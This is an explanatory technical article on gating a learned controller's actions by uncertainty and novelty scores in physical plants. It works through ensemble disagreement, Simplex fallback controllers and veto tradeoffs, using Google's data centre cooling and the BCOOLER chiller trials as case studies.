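# Using uncertainty and novelty detection to block actions from learned controllers in physical plants

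## How an uncertainty gate works

An uncertainty gate is a runtime rule that accepts, rejects or weakens a learned controller's actions according to a score for uncertainty or novelty. A learned controller chooses actions using a model fitted to data, whereas a conventional controller follows rules written by an engineer. The plant is the physical system under control, such as a chiller installation, a boiler, an electricity network or a robot arm. Operators use learned controllers mainly to save energy or raise output, but their models are only as good as the data they were fitted to, so the gate is there for when the plant eventually meets conditions that the data did not cover.

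### The control loop and its silent failures

A chiller plant, for example, makes cold water for a building. Sensors measure water temperatures, flows, electrical power and the weather outside. A controller reads these measurements and chooses setpoints, which are target values such as chilled water at 7 °C. Valves, pumps and compressors, each with its own simple controls, then adjust to reach the targets. The water warms or cools, the sensors measure the result, and the loop repeats, perhaps every five minutes.

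A conventional controller might start a second chiller whenever the first passes 80% of its capacity. Many learned controllers instead use a predictive model, which takes the current measurements and a candidate set of setpoints and forecasts a quantity such as the power the plant will draw over the next hour. A search routine tries hundreds of candidates and picks the one with the lowest forecast. Other learned controllers choose actions directly from the measurements, without a forecast.

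Neither kind has a built-in mechanism to stop when the measurements leave the range of the training data. A neural network returns a number for every input. If the records cover outdoor temperatures up to 30 °C, the forecast for 38 °C comes out in the same format as the forecast for 20 °C. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) write in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that neural networks "tend to produce overconfident predictions". The search routine makes the problem worse. It selects for low forecasts, and therefore for forecasts that are too low, and a model tends to make its largest errors where it has the least data.

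Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution, or OOD. A University of York review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, lists ways in which such inputs arise. A sensor mounting can degrade, one software module can use Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, the weather can go beyond what the designers anticipated, or someone can use the machine in a setting it was not built for. Some data are also too expensive or dangerous to collect, which may be the most awkward cause for industrial plants. Operators don't run a boiler near its limits just to collect training data, so the records are sparsest where a mistake would do the most damage.

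### Score, threshold, response

The gate sits between the controller and the equipment. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in a tutorial called *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the general form of any such device. It takes the plant's state x and the action u that the main controller wants, and it returns the action that the equipment will carry out. Most of the time the two actions are the same. An uncertainty gate is the special case in which the decision to intervene depends on a score s and a threshold τ:

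apply u if s(x, u) ≤ τ; otherwise respond.

The response can take several forms, and they differ more than they might seem to. A gate can discard the one candidate action and let the search routine choose among the rest. This keeps the learned controller in charge, but it needs a plan for the moment when no candidates remain. A gate can penalise uncertain candidates, ranking each by its forecast cost plus a multiple of its uncertainty:

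J(u) = forecast cost(u) + λ · s(x, u).

A penalty doesn't block any action outright, because a large enough forecast saving outweighs it, and spuriously large savings are typical of a model operating outside the range of its data. A gate can also limit the size of the action, for instance by letting the chilled-water setpoint move half a degree when the controller requested three. This slows the plant's move away from the conditions in the data but doesn't prevent it, since ten half-degree steps take less than an hour at one step every five minutes. The most drastic response is to switch the plant to a fallback controller, the conventional one that would otherwise have run it.

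Which responses are available depends on what the gate scores. Some gates score only the state, s(x): are today's temperatures, flows and loads like those in the records? Every candidate action then gets the same score, so the gate has no basis for preferring one over another, and handing over is the natural response. Other gates score the action in its state, s(x, u). This matters because a familiar state and a familiar action can make an unfamiliar pair. The plant may have seen many cold nights, and many occasions with all its chillers running, and never both together. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, build the dependence into their mathematics. They write the error of a learned model as

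d(x, u) = d₁(x) + d₂(x)u,

so that the error can grow with the size of the action as well as vary with the state. Earlier work often dropped the second term for simplicity. Keeping it, they argue, gives a much less conservative estimate of where the system can operate safely.

### Measuring uncertainty

The most common score comes from training several models on the same task and measuring how far their predictions spread. Suppose M networks forecast values μ₁ to μ_M, with average μ*. Ensemble disagreement is the standard deviation

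s = √[ (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)² ].

The forecasts of the networks in an ensemble converge where data are plentiful, because every network has to fit the same points, and diverge where there are no data, because each network extrapolates differently. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default. They train each network on the whole training set, but shuffle the data and start from different random parameters. In their experiments, this worked better than the older method of training each network on a random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

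A single network can also estimate its own variance. It has two outputs, a forecast μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and training minimises

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x),

where y is the value that actually occurred. A large stated variance softens the penalty for a large error in the second term but raises the first, so exaggeration in either direction costs something. The stated variance therefore tracks the scatter in the training data. Outside those data, though, it is one more extrapolation by the same network, with nothing to hold it in place.

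The deep-ensemble method combines the two. Each of the M networks supplies a forecast and a variance, and the combined variance is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*².

Rearranged, this is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their forecasts. The average variance represents random (aleatoric) noise from sensor error, gusts of wind or people opening doors, which more data of the same kind would not remove. The variance of the forecasts represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data.

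In an invented example, five networks forecast a chiller plant's power draw at 498, 501, 500, 503 and 498 kW, each with its own standard deviation of 10 kW. The average forecast is 500 kW, the disagreement is 1.9 kW and the combined standard deviation is 10.2 kW, nearly all of it noise. For another set of setpoints, the same networks forecast 440, 520, 470, 560 and 510 kW. The average is again 500 kW, so a search routine that looked only at averages would treat the two candidates as equal, but the disagreement is now 41 kW. A gate meant to detect a lack of training data should act on the disagreement, because using the combined variance would also reject actions in regimes that are noisy but familiar. Noise still matters for safety, since a noisy temperature forecast close to a limit is a hazard however much data supports it, but the remedy is a wider margin from the limit.

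Many engineers skip the variance outputs and use only the spread of plain forecasts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this shortcut on a toy problem, twenty noisy points on the curve y = x³, and found that it worked less well than networks that also learn their variance. Combining several such networks improved the results further, especially away from the training points. The test is small, but it is evidence against treating the spread of forecasts alone as a calibrated error bar, meaning one whose size matches the actual errors.

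Another family of scores ignores the forecast and compares the input with the training data. A novelty detector of this kind may estimate the density p(x) of the data and take

s(x) = −log p(x)

as its score, which is high where past readings are rare. It may measure the distance to the centre of the data, with allowance for how the variables move together. Or it may use an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. With x̂ as the rebuilt version, the score is the reconstruction error

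s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

An autoencoder trained on normal operation learns its regularities, such as power rising with load, and poorly reconstructs readings that break them. Hodge and colleagues note that reconstruction error is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution. A gate makes most of its close decisions there. All three scores apply equally well to the pair (x, u).

### What a low score does not establish

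Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence of an accurate forecast than it looks, because they all learned from the same records. If a flow meter read 5% high for the whole training period, all five will agree on forecasts with that error in them. Safety engineers know well that copies of a component share its design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles and similar systems, makes the same point about learned components and recommends redundancy between different kinds of algorithm or sensor over replication of one kind. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, and suitable only for verification before deployment and for systems that need little risk reduction.

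Novelty is an imperfect sign that a model will be wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) separate three things a monitor could check: whether conditions are those the designers intended, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model is likely to be right about this particular input. Because models sometimes generalise correctly to inputs far from their training data and sometimes fail on inputs in the middle of it, resemblance is, on their account, a rough proxy for accuracy. Accuracy is in turn a proxy for safety. Hodge and colleagues complain that some researchers conflate these, treating "in distribution" as if it meant "safe" and judging a detector's safety by its accuracy.

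The York review blurs a distinction that matters to a plant operator. It associates lack of knowledge with new kinds of object or situation, and random noise with shifts in the input, such as a blurred image. That pairing does not hold for a chiller plant. A record heatwave is a shift in the inputs, but the uncertainty it causes comes largely from lack of knowledge, because data from one more hot summer would greatly reduce it.

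### Gates and hard constraints

A hard constraint is a fixed limit on actions or plant states that applies regardless of the model's confidence. Engineers usually write it as an inequality, φ(x) ≥ 0, for example to keep pressure below the vessel's rating or water flow above the manufacturer's minimum. The gate measures how well data support a prediction, so an action can pass the gate and still be forbidden because it violates a constraint. An action can also satisfy every constraint and fail the gate.

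A chiller's minimum water flow might once have been 50% of the design value. The plant ran for two winters at 55%, and then a tube failed and the operator raised the minimum to 60%. The training records still contain many low-energy, uneventful hours at 55%. All the networks correctly predict that going back to 55% would save energy, so the disagreement score is tiny. The gate therefore lets the action through, and only the hard constraint stops it.

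Suppose that, on a mild night just after a new pump is installed, the learned controller proposes raising the chilled-water setpoint from 7 °C to 7.5 °C. No record combines that pump with that load, so the forecasts of power draw vary widely and the gate rejects the action. The change would have been harmless, because the building hardly needs cooling and every temperature is far from its limit. Only the amount of money it would save was uncertain.

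A sensible design therefore gives the two tests different jobs. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), from a Chinese robotics company, describes this division most clearly. A learned model predicts the risk and progress of each candidate movement and ranks the candidates. A separate deterministic check, built from the robot's geometry, joint limits and braking distance, removes every candidate that breaks a limit. The ranking can change which permitted action the robot takes, but it can never add an action to the permitted set, however confident the model is. Across 600 trials of simulated manipulation tasks, the full system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than one with the deterministic check alone. But the learned model still failed to flag 14% of collisions, which is why the paper bases no guarantee on it. The paper also acknowledges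 that the deterministic check covers only the hazards in its model of the robot, which excludes a payload nobody entered or an obstacle in a sensor's blind spot.

### Two kinds of error

A gate makes a false veto when it rejects an action that would have been safe, and a missed veto when it accepts one that turns out to be harmful. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If nearly all its proposals are safe and the gate wrongly rejects 1% of them, there will be about three false vetoes a day, or a little over a thousand a year. These will not be evenly spread, because uncertainty scores depend on weather and load, which change slowly. A year's worth could fall within three and a half days of one heatwave, with the fallback controller running throughout.

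Raising the threshold reduces false vetoes but lets more harmful actions through. To see how steep this tradeoff can be, suppose that the scores of safe actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of harmful actions have the same distribution but with mean 2. Real scores don't fit these curves so neatly, but the tradeoff has the same general form.

| Threshold | Safe actions rejected | False vetoes a day | Harmful actions accepted |
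|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 46 | 16% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 7 | 50% |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 3 | 63% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 84% |

In the row with a 1% false-veto rate, the gate misses nearly two-thirds of the harmful actions. The rarer harmful actions are, the larger the share of vetoes that are false. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, the same row produces about 27 false vetoes for every harmful action stopped, and an operator reading the log could understandably conclude that the gate is always wrong. Only a score that separates the two curves further improves both columns at once.

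An operator can set the false veto rate using only records of normal operation. If the operator scores all the records and puts the threshold at the 99th percentile, 1% of similar data will exceed it. Conformal methods turn this into a formal guarantee, under assumptions about how similar the new data are. Estimating the missed veto rate, however, requires examples of harmful actions, and a well-run plant has almost none. Operators therefore usually choose the threshold based on the false veto rate.

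How to weigh false alarms against missed dangers depends on the harm each causes. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lifts with fighter aircraft. A lift door that reopens needlessly annoys people, who can take the stairs, but one that closes on somebody can injure them, so the designer accepts many false alarms. The American air force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over an F-16 when it is about to hit the ground, was designed to avoid false alarms. One pilot interviewed during its development thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. They also had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and used those flights to set a rule that the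 system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

A chiller plant is more like the lift. A false veto loses a few minutes of savings while conventional control runs the plant, whereas a missed veto might overheat a hall full of computers. That favours a low threshold, up to a point. A learned controller that is switched out for half the day saves half as much, which may not justify what the firm pays for it. Zhong and colleagues want the frequency of fallback reported next to the collision rate because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use.

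### Handing over to a controller that can cope

All of this assumes that the fallback controller is safe once it takes over. Control engineers have studied that assumption for decades through the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that can't be fully verified with a simple one that has been. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois set out the principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

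In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast but untrusted program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If it is not, a slow but trusted program sorts the list instead. Engineers often cannot check whether a control command is correct, but they can check whether the simple controller could still stabilise the plant after the command is carried out. Simplex rejects the command if that recovery might not be possible, and otherwise accepts it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can handle.

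The crucial distinction is between states that are allowed and states from which the fallback can keep things that way. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate it with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it breaks no rule, and no driver on earth can save it. With maximum braking a, distance d and speed v, it can stop only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

Stopping from 100 miles an hour at a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared takes about 125 metres. States that satisfy the inequality are recoverable, and the hand-over has to happen while the plant is in one of them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to ensure this, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the plant could move in one time step and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller region.

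A gate on a chiller plant must trip while the conventional fallback controller still has time to restart the chillers. Suppose that a learned controller has shut down two of three chillers when the gate hands over, that restarting one takes ten minutes, and that the computer hall warms by 0.5 °C a minute in the meantime. The fallback then needs 5 °C of headroom. Decisions come every five minutes, so the gate needs another 2.5 °C to allow for the wait, or 7.5 °C in total. If the gate trips when the hall is only 3 °C below its limit, the hall will exceed the limit before a chiller restarts, even if the fallback works correctly.

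An uncertainty score doesn't measure whether the fallback can still recover the plant. It may stay low while the plant drifts through well-documented states towards the edge of the recoverable region, and rise only afterwards. A plant that relies on a gate therefore needs a separate check on recoverability. Engineers can work out the recoverable region in advance, but this is laborious for complicated plants and tends to give an over-cautious answer. Alternatively, the control system can check at run time by simulating what would happen if the proposed action went ahead and the fallback took over immediately afterwards. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a state known to be safe, the action goes ahead. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that such run-time checks can replace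 an advance proof that the fallback is safe.

The simulation needs a model of the plant, but the learned model is least trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions. Wang and colleagues use ensemble disagreement to bound the model's error. They assume that the plant's true behavior differs from the ensemble's average forecast by at most a chosen multiple of the disagreement, and compute which states remain safe under the worst error within that bound. A larger multiple gives a smaller safe region. Safety is guaranteed only if the real error stays within the bound, which they describe as heuristic. If all the networks make the same error, the bound fails and the guarantee no longer holds. A physical model from an engineering textbook may be a better choice for the simulation because, although cruder, it doesn't depend on the training data.

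The fallback also has to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the safety controller or the switching logic malfunctions, the guarantee no longer holds. Uncertainty gates have the same weakness, since one stuck sensor can send bad readings to the uncertainty score, the learned controller and the fallback at once.

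A gate that returns control to the learned controller as soon as the score falls below the threshold may switch back and forth at every decision. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this chatter can wear out actuators. The usual remedies are to set a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it away, or to use a latch that keeps the fallback in charge until a separate condition holds, such as a fixed period of stable running or an operator's approval.

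## Google's data centres: discarding low-confidence cooling actions

In 2018 Google let a learned controller run the cooling in several of its data centres without a person approving each action. The controller estimated its confidence in every candidate action and discarded the low-confidence ones. Google developed it from an advisory system built two years earlier with DeepMind, its London AI laboratory.

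### From advice to direct control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory system. The engineers trained an ensemble of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to forecast power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that no energy was used for cooling or lost in the electrical system. Two more ensembles forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would not take the plant past an operating limit.

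On a live data centre, the system cut cooling energy by 40% and the overhead part of PUE by 15%, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead at that site. The published evidence is a graph of one typical day, on which PUE fell sharply when the recommendations were switched on and rose again when they were switched off. This is decent evidence that the recommendations had an effect, but one day of data is not enough to estimate a year's savings reliably.

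Operators still had to vet each recommendation and carry it out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators had learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But following its advice took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. Direct control made that possible, but it also meant that operators no longer vetted each action, so software had to reject the odd-looking ones.

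### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, the controller sends a snapshot of the cooling system to Google's cloud, where neural networks forecast how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. For each of the billions of possible combinations, the controller calculates its confidence that the combination is a good one, and it eliminates those with low confidence. From the rest, it selects the one that would use the least energy while satisfying the safety constraints. The software checks the chosen actions against a list of constraints written by the data centre's operators and sends them to the site, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

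Discarding a good action by mistake may do little harm on an ordinary day, since there are billions of candidates and the next best is probably almost as good. In a record heatwave, the predictions for all the candidates might be uncertain. Gamble and Gao don't explain what the controller does if it discards every candidate.

They also do not define a "good action". Confidence could refer to the energy forecast, the temperature forecast or both. If it covers only energy, the gate mainly prevents higher electricity bills, and an action would pass if its energy forecast were well supported, even if its temperature forecast were doubtful.

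### A patented version of the score

The closest thing to a published formula is a DeepMind patent, *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks*, filed in January 2017 and granted in 2020. Evans, Gao and colleagues (2020) first divide each continuous setting into steps. For example, a valve that can be anywhere from closed to open gets 21 positions. Seven settings divided this finely already give 1.8 billion combinations, so Gamble and Gao's figure of "billions" is plausible.

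Constraint models then forecast quantities such as temperature and pressure over the next hour, and the system removes every combination whose forecast breaks a limit. An ensemble forecasts PUE for the combinations that remain. Its networks differ because each one learns from a different sample of the records or has a different architecture. The system ranks the combinations by

mean PUE + λ₁ × standard deviation of the PUE forecasts,

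where λ₁ is a constant chosen in advance, and picks the lowest. This is the penalty form of response from the previous section, with ensemble disagreement as the score. The patent also has an exploration mode, which subtracts the second term instead of adding it and so favours combinations on which the networks disagree.

Suppose the networks forecast a PUE of 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.005 for one combination, and 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.03 for another. With λ₁ = 1, the penalised values are 1.105 and 1.11, so the system picks the first combination. With λ₁ = 0.5, they are 1.1025 and 1.095, so it picks the second, less certain one. A gate that eliminated every combination with a standard deviation above 0.02 would reject the second one however large its forecast saving.

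Gamble and Gao describe eliminating low-confidence actions, while the patent describes penalising them. The 2018 controller may therefore have used a different rule, and their account does not link it to the patent. The live system could still have shared a weakness in the patent's method. The penalty applies to disagreement over PUE, while the temperature limit depends on forecasts by learned models. If those forecasts are wrong in unfamiliar conditions, an action that will overheat the hall can pass the constraint filter and rank well.

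### Eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms, of which only one depends on the model's confidence.

| Mechanism | When it acts | Depends on model confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Before an action | Yes |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and on site | Before an action | No |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | Throughout | No |
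| Continuous monitoring for broken constraints | Throughout | No |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | After a constraint is broken | No |
| Smooth transfer, to prevent sudden changes | During a failover | No |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | After AI control ends | No |
| Human override | At any time | No |

The other seven can therefore still work when the networks are confidently wrong. The local check is probably the most valuable, because it runs at the site with its own list of limits and leaves the operators in charge of the boundaries. The cloud check is less independent if it relies on forecasts, as the patent's does. For example, it needs a forecast to check a limit on next hour's temperature, though not to check one on a pump's speed. Neither check would catch a hazard missing from both lists.

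Automatic failover starts only after the controller has broken a constraint. Gamble and Gao don't mention testing whether the plant could still recover at that point, but such a test may have been unnecessary if the operators set their limits with enough margin.

### The reported savings

Gamble and Gao measure performance in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is a unit of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kW. When direct control began, performance was 12% better than before AI control, and nine months later it was around 30% better. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to extra training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period.

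The data may well be the main reason, but the comparison can't separate its effect from the weather's. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was struck that the controller had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which suggests that the savings vary with the season. The graph plots a trailing twelve-month average but starts in September 2017 and ends in July 2018. Its early points must either average fewer than twelve months or include months before direct control, and Gamble and Gao don't say which. Savings measured against past performance also include the effects of any repairs or other improvements made in the meantime.

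Google restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This restriction makes it hard to judge how much the gate contributed. In a narrow range, the controller stays close to conditions that the records cover well, so the networks should mostly agree and the gate should have little to reject. The gate would matter more as the range widened.

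### What Google did not publish

Gamble and Gao don't give the formula for confidence or the threshold below which the controller discards an action, so another operator can't reproduce the check or test whether its scores track actual errors. They also don't report how often the controller rejected actions, which could be anywhere from almost never to nearly always.

The most serious omission is a test without the gate. Google reported safe operation with eight mechanisms and a narrowed range all in place, but the constraints alone could have produced the same record. The engineers could have checked this safely by logging the action the controller would have chosen without the gate, without executing it, and counting how often it differed from the chosen action or broke a constraint in simulation.

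In 2016 Evans and Gao promised a publication on how they had built the advisory system, but the 2018 account of direct control was another blog post. A limited search found no statement by Google from 2025 or 2026 about whether the controller is still running, how far its operating range has widened or how its gate performs. The shortage of evidence extends beyond Google. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that algorithms for learned cooling control have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

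### A simpler controller on the server floor

Google published much more about another cooling experiment. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, December 2018) describes a controller for the fans and water valves that cool the air on a server floor. Model-predictive control uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then plans again from new measurements. This controller replanned every 30 seconds.

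The model is linear, with no neural network:

x[t] = Σ Aₖx[t−k] + Σ Bₖu[t−k] + C d[t−1], for k = 1 to 5.

Here x holds the temperatures and air pressures, u the fan speeds and valve positions, and d the disturbances that the controller can't change (the servers' power use and the temperature of the incoming water). A, B and C are tables of numbers fitted to data. To reduce the data needed, the team let each measurement depend only on nearby equipment.

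To collect the data, they let each fan and valve wander at random within limits:

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v)), with v drawn evenly from −Δ to Δ.

The range from u_min to u_max came from past operation, and Δ limited the change in each step to protect the hardware. Where no past data exist, the paper suggests starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually. These hard constraints were essential because the first model predicted that nothing would change. The planning problem set no such limit on temperature and only penalised departures from the target.

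After three hours of exploration, the model was good enough to control the floor. The team compared it with a model trained on a week of records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data. Under comparable conditions, running costs averaged 110.2 with the exploration model and 117.9 with the model trained on records, in the controller's units. The existing controllers had kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model trained on their records may learn that fixed difference and miss the effect of the valves.

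The networks in an ensemble trained on such records could all learn that mistake, just as they would all learn a flow meter's error, and their disagreement score would stay low. More records of the same kind would increase the networks' confidence without correcting the mistake. A few hours of cautious, deliberate variation in the plant's settings can improve the model more than months of steady running, and the patent's exploration mode suggests that DeepMind's engineers also saw a need for such variation.

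Lazic and colleagues did not block actions when the model was uncertain. They used the size of its errors only for learning. After exploration ended, they updated the model with a new measurement if the forecast had missed it by more than two standard deviations. They noted that rare conditions or drift might require more exploration but did not address this problem.

Lazic and colleagues estimated that their approach could cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9%, but cautioned that a precise figure would need longer experiments. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) credits them with a 17.9% cost reduction. That matches the fall from 142.2 to 116.7 in the controller's mathematical cost function, which Lazic and colleagues distinguish from monetary cost. In the same comparison, the old controllers were cheaper when the servers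 were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cool.

Jadhav and Liu also write, incorrectly, that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim of 2016 for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Lazic and colleagues credit DeepMind with showing that machine learning could improve PUE. They call their own work complementary, because DeepMind had adjusted the water plant and their controller ran the server floor. They did not test the two systems against each other. In the NIPS reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one referee asked for a comparison with DeepMind's system or a reason why none was possible. Jadhav and Liu's objection is still fair, because the evidence for the 2016 and 2018 savings comes from company blog posts.

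### Whether the 2018 system was reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from the results of actions how to earn the most reward over time. Gamble and Gao never use the term. They describe networks that forecast the results of candidate actions and a search that picks the best, which could equally be predictive control. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source establishes it.

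Some evidence does link Google's system to reinforcement learning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes the algorithm of a later commercial system and presents that work as building on expertise from Google's data centres. TWIML's *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage* relays a press report that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had suggested the 2016 system used something like Deep Q Networks, DeepMind's reinforcement-learning method for Atari games. This evidence is second-hand and concerns the advisory system. The patent is more specific. In one version, the networks forecast PUE over the next day, assuming the system will keep taking the best action every hour, which is close to what a reinforcement-learning value function estimates.

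The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Lazic and colleagues call their own model-predictive controller reinforcement learning. But the distinction affects what a confidence score means. Operators can check a forecast of the next hour against the meters an hour later. A forecast that assumes the best actions all day is harder to check, because its error also depends on what the controller does next.

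## Two commercial chiller plants: ensemble disagreement as a safety margin

DeepMind and Google published much more about a later controller, which they tested in 2021 on the chiller plants of two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues call the controller BCOOLER (BVE-based COnstrained Optimization Learner with Ensemble Regularization) and describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in the 2018 system in Google's data centres. They give the gate's formula and settings, so readers can follow a single decision from start to finish.

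### The plants and the networks

One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites, a set of rules called the Sequence of Operations normally determines which equipment runs and at what setpoints, and these rules served as the fallback controller. When BCOOLER was in control, it sent the building management system new setpoints every five minutes.

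The task was harder than cooling a data centre because demand changes as people come and go, and because BCOOLER had to coordinate several chillers, which meant more actions and constraints.

| Part of BCOOLER | Size |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings used as inputs | 50, out of 176 available |
| Actions | 12 |
| Constraints on actions | 59 |
| Constraints on predicted sensor readings | 24 |
| Networks in the ensemble | 10 |
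| Forecasts by each network | 25 |
| Forecast horizon | 15 minutes |
| Candidates scored in each decision | up to 100,000 |

The 12 actions include a water temperature for each of three chillers, a temperature for the cooling towers, pump flows and the number of machines of each type to run. The 59 action constraints are hard, and the software can check them before it sends an action. The other 24 constraints limit future sensor readings, so checking them requires a forecast. One of these is a temperature limit that depends on six other measurements and values chosen by the facility manager.

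Each network makes 25 forecasts for the next 15 minutes. One is the average power use, and each of the others is either the highest value of a reading that has an upper limit or the lowest value of a reading that has a lower limit. All ten networks have the same design and learn from the same records by minimising squared error. They differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the data. The team retrained them every day, but a month of operation supplied only about 10,000 examples.

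The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, which is unusual. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on advanced control of heating and cooling in real buildings, and every reinforcement-learning controller in those papers had trained in a simulator first. BCOOLER learned from the plants themselves, so any early mistakes would happen on real equipment.

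### One decision, line by line

The software first builds a list of candidate actions. Even with four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations, so the software works through the settings one at a time, dropping combinations that break an action constraint. Most candidates are small changes from the current settings, with a few larger ones. About 100,000 usually remain, and if there are more, the software keeps a random sample of roughly that size. It has one minute for the whole decision.

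The ten networks then forecast the results of every candidate. For each of the 25 outputs, the software calculates the average forecast μ and the standard deviation σ, which is the ensemble disagreement. The safety filter comes next. For a reading c with an upper limit u, a candidate survives only if

μ_c + α σ_c ≤ u, with α = 1.

For a lower limit, the test is the mirror image. A candidate has to pass all 24 tests.

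After the filter, the software draws a random number to decide whether to exploit what the networks have learned or to explore. In 95% of decisions it exploits, and picks the survivor with the lowest value of

μ_E + α σ_E,

where E is energy use. Uncertainty counts against a candidate here. In the other 5%, or about 14 decisions a day, the software explores. It gives each survivor the score

−μ_E + α σ_E

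and picks one at random, with a probability proportional to exp(β × score), where β = 0.01. Uncertainty now counts in a candidate's favour.

Suppose that the networks forecast 500 ± 5 kW for one survivor and 490 ± 20 kW for another. When exploiting, the software picks the first, because 505 is lower than 510. When exploring, it scores them −495 and −470, so it is more likely to pick the second. If the scores are in kilowatts (Luo and colleagues don't give the unit), the second is only 28% more likely to be picked than the first. Exploration would then be a fairly random draw from the survivors, with a mild preference for those with low forecast power and high uncertainty.

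The filter runs before the random draw, so an exploratory action has to pass the same 24 tests as any other. It can pass because each output has its own deviation. A candidate can have an uncertain energy forecast, where a mistake wastes some electricity, and still have a well-supported temperature forecast. But a candidate unlike anything in the records is likely to be uncertain on every output, so the filter tends to remove the candidates from which the networks would learn most about the limits.

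The filter and the energy score use the same α. An operator who raised it to 2 for a safer temperature margin would therefore also double the penalty on uncertain energy forecasts, and the controller would stay closer to familiar settings. Using two separate constants would avoid this.

The building management system runs its own safety checks on the chosen action and can change it before passing it to the equipment.

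### The margin at a 45°F limit

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F. For one candidate, the networks forecast a peak of 44.2°F with a deviation of 0.3°F. The sum is 44.5°F, so the candidate passes. For another, they forecast 43.9°F with a deviation of 1.4°F, and the filter removes it because the sum is 45.3°F. Both candidates would pass on the average forecasts alone, and the second would look safer.

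If the deviation were calibrated and the errors followed a normal distribution, the first candidate would have a 0.4% chance of exceeding the limit and the second a 22% chance. A candidate exactly on the filter's boundary would have a 16% chance. The search is likely to pick candidates near the boundary, because warmer water generally takes less energy to produce. Setting α = 2 would reduce the chance at the boundary to 2.3% but cause more false vetoes. A 16% chance is too high for a limit that must always hold, but the team could tolerate small violations of these limits and considered it impossible to guarantee anything about future readings.

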